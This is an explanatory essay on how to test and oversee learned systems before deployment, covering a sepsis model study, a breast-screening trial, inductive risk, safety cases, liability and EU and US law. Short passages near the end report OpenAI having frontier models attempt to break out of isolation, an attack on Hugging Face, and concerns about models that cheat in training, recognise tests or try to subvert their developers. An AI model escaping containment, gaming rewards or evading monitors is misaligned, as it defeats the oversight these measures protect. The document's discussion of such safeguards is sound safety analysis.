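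In 2021 Andrew Wong and co-authors at the University of Michigan published a study testing Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at the university's hospital. They measured how often the model gave a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Random scoring would do this 50% of the time. Epic's own documents reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan study found 63%.

Sepsis developed in 2,552 of the stays. At an alarm threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays (18%), but only 843 of these involved sepsis. Staff would have had to examine about eight patients to find each real case, and the model still missed 1,709 cases (67%). Doctors had failed to treat 183 of the detected cases in time. An alarm could have helped most in these cases, which made up 7% of all the patients with sepsis.

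Part of the gap probably comes from what the developer counted as sepsis and when. Epic had relied on billing codes to decide which patients had the condition, while the Michigan researchers used clinical criteria. The model's inputs also included whether a doctor had ordered antibiotics. Such an order, like the timing of blood tests in D'Amour and colleagues' kidney model, is a clue to what the staff already suspect. In 2024 Fahad Kamran and co-authors, also at Michigan, counted only the scores from before doctors had shown signs of suspecting sepsis, and found that the model did about as well as chance.

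Epic objected that the Michigan team had not first tuned the model to its hospital. The medical news site STAT reported that Epic changed the model substantially in 2022. Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on antibiotic orders. It also began recommending that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

The Michigan figures therefore describe the older model. An update makes past results weaker evidence, whether they were good or bad, so these figures are no longer a fair estimate of the current version's performance. The newer model needs its own tests, and a hospital that trains it on local patients has a version that no other hospital has tested.

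Wong and his co-authors measured how well the model picked out patients, not whether patients benefited from its use. A mediocre alarm might save lives on a ward where nurses have time to check every warning, while a more accurate one might make no difference where doctors would have noticed the same patients anyway, or where staff have learned to ignore alarms. Measuring the benefit requires comparing what happens to similar patients with and without the system.

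### A randomised trial of breast screening

MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast cancer screening, made such a comparison. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read each mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned about 106,000 women to the usual procedure or one with AI support. In the AI group, a program gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores up to 9, two radiologists read the rest, and the program marked suspicious areas for them.

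Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in age, health and everything else, including features nobody measured. A difference in results that is too large to be due to chance must therefore come from the difference in procedure. This conclusion doesn't require understanding how the program works or assuming that its training images resembled those of the women in the trial. If the two sets of images had been too different, the AI group would have had worse results.

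Veronica Hernström and co-authors reported the first full results in 2025. The radiologists found 338 cancers in the AI group (6.4 per thousand women) and 262 in the other group (5.0 per thousand). False alarms were about equally common, at 1.5% and 1.4%. The AI group needed 44% fewer readings.

Finding more cancers isn't necessarily an advantage, since some might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. Many of these are aggressive tumours that screening ought to catch. In 2026, Jessie Gommers and co-authors reported 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. Screening had found $338/(338+82)$, or 80.5%, of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% of those in the other.

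The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI, but chance could easily explain the difference, since the results were compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. Before the trial, the researchers had decided to count the new procedure as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20%, and they did. Even with 106,000 women, the trial only narrowly met this standard for an outcome that affects fewer than two in a thousand. A company comparing knife injuries in homes with and without its robot would probably need a much larger trial, because such injuries are even rarer.

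In the trial, the program sorted the images and marked suspicious areas, but radiologists made the decisions, so the results apply to the whole procedure and don't show how the program would do by itself. They also come from one country, one program, one maker's mammography machines and fairly experienced radiologists. A clinic with different machines or less experienced staff has to judge whether those differences matter, because random assignment within Sweden doesn't answer that question. The reduction in readings would also be different in the United States, where a single radiologist usually reads each mammogram, because most of the reduction in Sweden came from dropping the second reading.

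## Deciding whether to deploy when the evidence is limited

The MASAI researchers could not have learned from any data that 20% was the right limit for an increase in interval cancers, because the right limit depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with the work the new procedure saves.

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that evidence never verifies a hypothesis completely, so anyone who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. We want much better evidence that a drug doesn't contain a lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Carl Hempel later called the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis *inductive risk*.

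### How much evidence is enough

Suppose a successful handover does an amount of good $b$, a failed one does harm $H$, and the robot fails with probability $p$. On average, a handover does more good than harm if

$$(1-p)\,b - p\,H > 0, \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p < \frac{b}{b+H}.$$

If a dropped knife does 100,000 times as much harm as a successful handover does good, selling the robot to hand over knives does more good than harm only if it fails less than about once in 100,000 handovers. By the $3/p$ rule, the company needs about 300,000 handovers without a failure to support this with 95% confidence, and they must be representative of those in customers' homes. A test team that completed one handover a minute, day and night, would take about seven months.

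If a spilled cup of tea does only ten times as much harm as a successful handover does good, the robot is worth using as long as fewer than one handover in 11 fails. Its error rate of twelve in a thousand is far below that limit, so the company's existing test supports selling it to hand over mugs, at least in kitchens like the fifty tested. For knives, the same error rate would be about 1,200 times the limit.

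The choice of 95% is also a judgement about acceptable risk. For 99% confidence the company needs about 460,000 clean handovers, and for 99.9% about 690,000. It could instead consider only the expected failure rate. If every failure rate seemed equally plausible before the test, the expected rate after $n$ clean handovers is $1/(n+2)$, so about 100,000 would be enough. But the company would need to justify that starting assumption, and if it stops at 100,000 it accepts a larger chance that it was just lucky.

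The formula also adds up benefits and harms without regard to who receives them. The customer gains convenience and the company earns money, but a toddler who never agreed to the risk may be injured. Someone who thinks a positive total isn't enough to justify this will demand a lower failure rate than the formula gives.

An obvious objection to Rudner is that scientists can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to others. Rudner answered that anyone who reports a probability of $p$ has accepted the hypothesis that the probability is $p$. This answer is not very convincing, since people can state how confident they are without first deciding to accept that they are that confident.

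Heather Douglas gives a better answer in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). She argues that scientists take inductive risks long before they have a probability to report. She discusses experiments that test whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals. A stricter standard of statistical significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Only a better experiment, such as one with more animals, reduces both kinds of error. Researchers face similar choices when they classify and interpret their data.

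The robot's makers face such a choice when a mug slips and the receiver just manages to catch it. Counting this as a success lowers the error rate. An executive who sees only the 1.2% figure can't undo the decision and may not know that anyone made it. Often nobody made it consciously. Magnus (2022), in *The scope of inductive risk*, points out that when people follow conventions without reflection or rely on opaque algorithms, the values behind a choice may be those of an institution or of people who set the convention long ago. For example, an engineer may use 95% because it is the software's default.

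### Values in the design of a learner

The philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson argued in 2024 that values enter even earlier, in the learning algorithm itself. Engineers have to justify the standard, such as simplicity, that a learner uses to choose among rules that fit the same data. Johnson thinks they will end up appealing to social and political considerations to do so, and she concludes that no algorithm could be free of values, even in principle.

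Sterkenburg thinks this conclusion is too hasty. In *Values in Machine Learning*, he points out that engineers often choose an inductive bias because they believe it is true of the task. The designers of a 1989 network for reading handwritten digits assumed that a detector useful in one part of an image is probably useful in others. Their reason for assuming this was about images, not anyone's interests. Hume's argument may show that such reasons have no ultimate justification, but values can't provide one either. If they could, they would solve the problem of induction, but wanting the robot to be safe, for example, is not evidence that it is.

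Sterkenburg nevertheless agrees that values and practical interests play a part in practice. The digit network's designers trained it with a measure of error that was convenient for calculation, rather than the number of mistakes. Their images came from mail that passed through the Buffalo post office, and somebody had to judge that this mail was representative enough. The network later had trouble with writing styles that were missing from the training data. The robot's makers have to decide how heavily training should penalise letting go too early compared with holding on too long, which depends on how much worse they consider a cut hand than an annoyed customer.

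Underdetermination alone therefore doesn't show that a learned rule contains value judgements. Deciding to accept the rule for use does require a value judgement, and Sterkenburg thinks Rudner's argument naturally applies to that decision. Sullivan, in *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, adds that greater inductive risk calls for stricter outside checks on a model and more transparency.

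Ratti (2026), in *Machine Learning and the Ethics of Induction*, sees an ethical problem in relying on the assumption that the world won't change drastically, because doing so can erode human agency. A robot that has learned to hold a customer's cup for her, for example, might keep doing so after she has recovered enough to hold it herself.

### Comparison with human judgement

The company might reply that no proof guarantees how a human carer will behave either. A new carer has also seen only a limited number of kitchens, and her employer trusts her in the next one by induction. Marino and Tamburrini grant the parallel. The reply works against anyone who rejects learned systems merely because no proof guarantees their behaviour, but it doesn't show that our evidence about robots is as good as our evidence about carers.

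A driving test takes less than an hour and includes very few of the situations a driver will meet. It works because examiners know a lot about people. Someone who can merge and park will almost certainly also recognise a child in the road, even if no child appeared during the test. Norton thinks inductions rely on facts of this kind. No comparable fact connects a robot's skill with mugs to its ability to recognise a toddler. Employers also know that people usually fail because they are tired, drunk or distracted, and rules about working hours and alcohol address these failures.

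Another difference is that copies of one system share their mistakes, as Waymo's cars did around school buses. Suppose each of 10,000 human carers has an independent 1% chance of a dangerous habit, such as offering knives blade first. Almost certainly, between 60 and 140 of them will have it. If 10,000 robots run the same software, and it has a 1% chance of the same flaw, there is a 1% chance that all of them have it; otherwise none do. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but a society that could cope with 100 dangerous carers might not cope with 10,000 dangerous robots. On the other hand, the company can correct all the robots with one update, while the carers have to unlearn the habit individually.

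Human performance is the right standard when the system replaces people who would otherwise do the same task under the same conditions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a human helper drops a knife once in 10,000 handovers and the robot once in 50,000. Replacing the helper prevents four out of five accidents. But if the harm from one accident is 100,000 times the benefit of a handover, the average harm per handover is about twice the benefit with the robot and ten times the benefit with the helper. Leaving the knife on the counter would be better than either, but a comparison between the robot and the helper leaves out that option. Such a comparison is also of little use for a home where nobody handed anyone knives before the robot arrived. A customer with a tremor also needs a comparison for people like her, not an average.

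### Restricting and supervising the robot

A company that can't collect 300,000 representative handovers can try to rely on fewer assumptions. The simplest way is to restrict the situations in which the robot may operate. If it only hands blunt objects to adults in well-lit rooms, its examples need to represent only those situations, and the robot can measure some of the conditions itself, such as the light.

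Other conditions are harder to enforce. To avoid handing things over near children, the robot needs a detector for children, which is probably another learned system. If a child is within reach in one handover out of 100 and the detector misses one child in 1,000, one handover in 100,000 goes ahead near an undetected child. That alone would use up the whole allowance for knives. The company may also leave out a condition that matters because nobody thought of it, and customers may ignore the ones it states.

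A robot that can abstain does not need a rule that is right in every case, as long as it recognises the cases in which the rule may be wrong. The PQ and TDS guarantees apply here only under assumptions about the correct rule that the company may be unable to check. Handing the decision to a person also relies on that person being available, attentive and correct. In one case, an assistant wrongly told a Waymo car that there was no active school bus.

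Having robots ask remote assistants for help can also require a lot of people. If 100,000 robots each make 20 handovers a day and ask for help in 2% of them, they send 40,000 requests a day. If each request takes a minute, answering them takes more than 80 people working a full day. Remote assistants also can't take over in the half second after a knife starts to slip.

If the company freezes the robot's learning before sale, it can compare the files to check that the robot in a customer's kitchen runs exactly the software it tested. Otherwise, it has to assume that whatever the robot learned after the test did no damage.

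A frozen rule can still become unsuitable when the household changes, and a robot that can't learn will keep repeating mistakes, such as dropping a mug. Freezing the weights may not keep behaviour constant either. For example, a language model that keeps notes about earlier tasks can act differently as its notes change.

To detect changes in the household, the company can monitor the robot's inputs and compare them with those in its test data. This lets it check part of the representativeness assumption after release. If customers start to ask for heavier objects or keep their kitchens darker, the company will see the change. But it can't tell from the inputs alone that the correct action has changed, for example because a customer has developed a tremor.

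Monitoring also has to avoid too many false alarms. A program that checks 200 features, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, raises about ten false alarms per check even when nothing has changed. If the company makes the program less sensitive, real changes will take longer to detect. The company could wait for accident reports instead, but then it would learn of a problem only after someone had been hurt.

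Staged release limits how many people the robot can harm. Suppose its true failure rate with knives is one in 10,000, ten times the limit, and each robot hands over 20 knives a day. If the company sells 100,000 robots at once, it can expect 200 accidents on the first day. If it starts with 100 homes, it can expect the first accident after about five days, and the chance of a whole month without one is 0.25%.

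A staged release is less likely to reveal a failure rate that is only slightly too high. If the rate is twice what is permitted, there is still about a 30% chance that 100 homes will go a month without a failure. The first customers may also be unrepresentative, since people who volunteer for a new robot are probably more patient than later buyers and less likely to have toddlers. Staged release also assumes that problems in an early stage stay small, which isn't always true.

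OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides the company's process into research, internal use and external release, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. The attack on Hugging Face began in what should have been the most contained stage. OpenAI concluded that it shouldn't rely on isolation alone. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and tests the isolation by having them try to break out.

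### Safety cases

Each of these precautions still requires assumptions, which are easy to lose track of. In industries such as aviation and nuclear power, companies set out the whole argument in a *safety case*. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define this as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way for developers of the most capable AI systems to explain why they think a system is safe enough, both in development and in deployment.

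The robot's safety case might start with the claim that it drops a knife less than once in 100,000 handovers in the homes the manual describes. That claim rests on narrower ones, for instance that the test kitchens resemble those homes, that the child detector works in them, and that the company will notice if conditions change. The company then gives its evidence for each narrower claim. A reviewer who would never have questioned a figure of 98.8% can now ask why the company believes that kitchens in Naples resemble the test kitchens.

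A safety case can't make up for missing evidence. Suppose its conclusion depends on ten claims and the company is 99% sure of each. The chance that at least one claim is false could be as high as 10%, which is far too much doubt to support a limit of one accident in 100,000. The safety case can also omit a hazard, and the people who write it usually work for the company that wants to sell the product.

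On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run with reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The proposal applies safety cases to training because agents can now do damage before anyone decides to release them. The guidelines don't cover internal or external deployment, according to *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* in The Indian Express.

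The documentation should address alignment, containment and monitoring. Developers would fix training tasks that reward cheating, track whether models recognise tests, attack their own isolation measures and store the agents' records so that nobody can alter them. Bu Shuqing describes the review procedure in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. A member of another team looks for flaws in the argument and writes a dissent, and the training team has to respond. Any one of several senior leaders can veto the run. If nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically.

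The dissent is a sensible remedy for an author's bias towards her own argument, but its writer and the people with a veto all work for OpenAI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the proposal but worries about its reliance on listing risks. He doubts that doing everything on the list would make a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if something stops it. That would give developers more to learn from, just as the robot's makers learn more if they record the mugs that people only just caught.

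OpenAI has since added outside reviewers. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz) describes the agreements it signed with four organisations in November 2026. One of them, Apollo Research, will examine claims, for example that training didn't reward models for subverting their developers and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. OpenAI may black out confidential evidence in the published reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the omissions affect its conclusions, but readers still have to take part of the argument on trust.

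Altman and Brockman, who lead OpenAI, suggested that companies should have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model crosses a set capability threshold. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the proposal does not specify who would enforce this. The proposal would base the thresholds partly on how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist concedes that this measure is hard to compare between laboratories and misses improvements that come from step-by-step reasoning.

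### Who answers for the harm

However carefully the company decides, some robot will eventually hurt someone. In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that nobody may then be responsible. Marino and Tamburrini set out his argument in these steps:

1. The programmers, manufacturer and user may be unable to predict what a learning robot will do, and so unable to choose their own actions accordingly.
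2. None of them therefore fully controls the chain of events that leads from building or using the robot to the damage.
3. People are responsible only for what they control, so none of them is responsible.
4. Nobody else is responsible either, which leaves a "responsibility gap" that traditional concepts can't bridge.

Marino and Tamburrini reject the third step as a general rule. It may hold for moral blame, but the law has long made people pay for damage they didn't control. Parents are sometimes liable for damage caused by their children, owners for their pets, and factory owners for their workers. Producers are liable for their goods on the principle that whoever benefits from an activity should also bear its disadvantages. For a learning robot, the important questions are therefore which damage society can tolerate and how to distribute the cost of compensation. Both can be answered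 without finding a guilty person.

This is a good reply about the customer's medical bills, but it doesn't show that anybody deserves blame, and Marino and Tamburrini don't claim that it does. The step from unpredictability to a lack of control is also doubtful. Someone who drops bricks off a roof can't predict where each will land, but he controls whether to drop them. The company can't predict a particular handover, but it can estimate how often handovers go wrong, and it chooses whether to sell the robot and for what use. If it sold the robot for handing over knives after twelve errors in a thousand tests, we could blame it without a new concept of responsibility.

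Liability without fault also changes the company's calculation. Suppose the company earns as much from each handover as the good it does. If the company pays for all the harm, it breaks even at the same failure rate as before, about one in 100,000. If only half of the injured people claim compensation, it breaks even at one in 50,000, so a robot with a failure rate between the two makes money while doing more harm than good. Money is also poor compensation for some injuries, so liability can't replace testing before the sale.

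### What the law requires

Article 9 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers of "high-risk" systems to manage risks throughout a system's life. They have to identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks, including those from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until they can judge the remaining risk acceptable. Before sale, they must test the system against measures and probability thresholds they set in advance. They also have to consider whether it is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Article 9 gives no figure for an acceptable failure rate, so providers have to make the value judgement Rudner described, but they can't adjust it after seeing the results.

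Article 15 requires a system to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently in these respects throughout its life. The instructions for use must state the level of accuracy and how the provider measured it. The robot's manual would therefore have to include an accuracy figure like the 98.8%. If a system continues to learn after sale, its developers must reduce the risk that biased outputs become inputs for its later operation.

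These duties were due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses listed in the act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already subject to certain EU safety laws, such as medical devices. Whether a household robot counts as high-risk depends on which product rules cover it and what checks they require.

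The EU's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies through national laws to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product. To hold a manufacturer liable, an injured person must prove the damage, a defect and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. When courts decide whether a product was defective, they must consider how its ability to keep learning affects its safety. According to the directive's preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for the harm this behaviour causes.

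Manufacturers can normally defend themselves by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when they sold the product. The directive removes this defence for defects that come from software or updates under the manufacturer's control. Courts must also presume a defect or a causal connection if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the injured person shows that it is likely. The manufacturer may rebut the presumption.

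A company may also escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, although member states can exclude this defence. The company might argue that no one could have known its network relied on elapsed time. An injured customer could reply that a test with slow receivers would have revealed this.

Since December 2022, American law has let manufacturers of medical devices ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorise a *predetermined change control plan* together with a device. The FDA's guidance for devices with AI recommends that the plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and their benefits and risks. After approval, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

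The manufacturer of a program that reads mammograms could, for example, plan to retrain it on images from a new brand of machine and commit beforehand to the tests that the retrained version must pass. This allows more learning than freezing the program, and the regulator can examine the tests before the manufacturer sees any results and is tempted to lower its standards. The EU's AI Act similarly doesn't require a new assessment for changes that a provider specified in advance. Neither approach helps with a change that the manufacturer didn't foresee, such as a hospital sending different patients for screening while the program stays the same.
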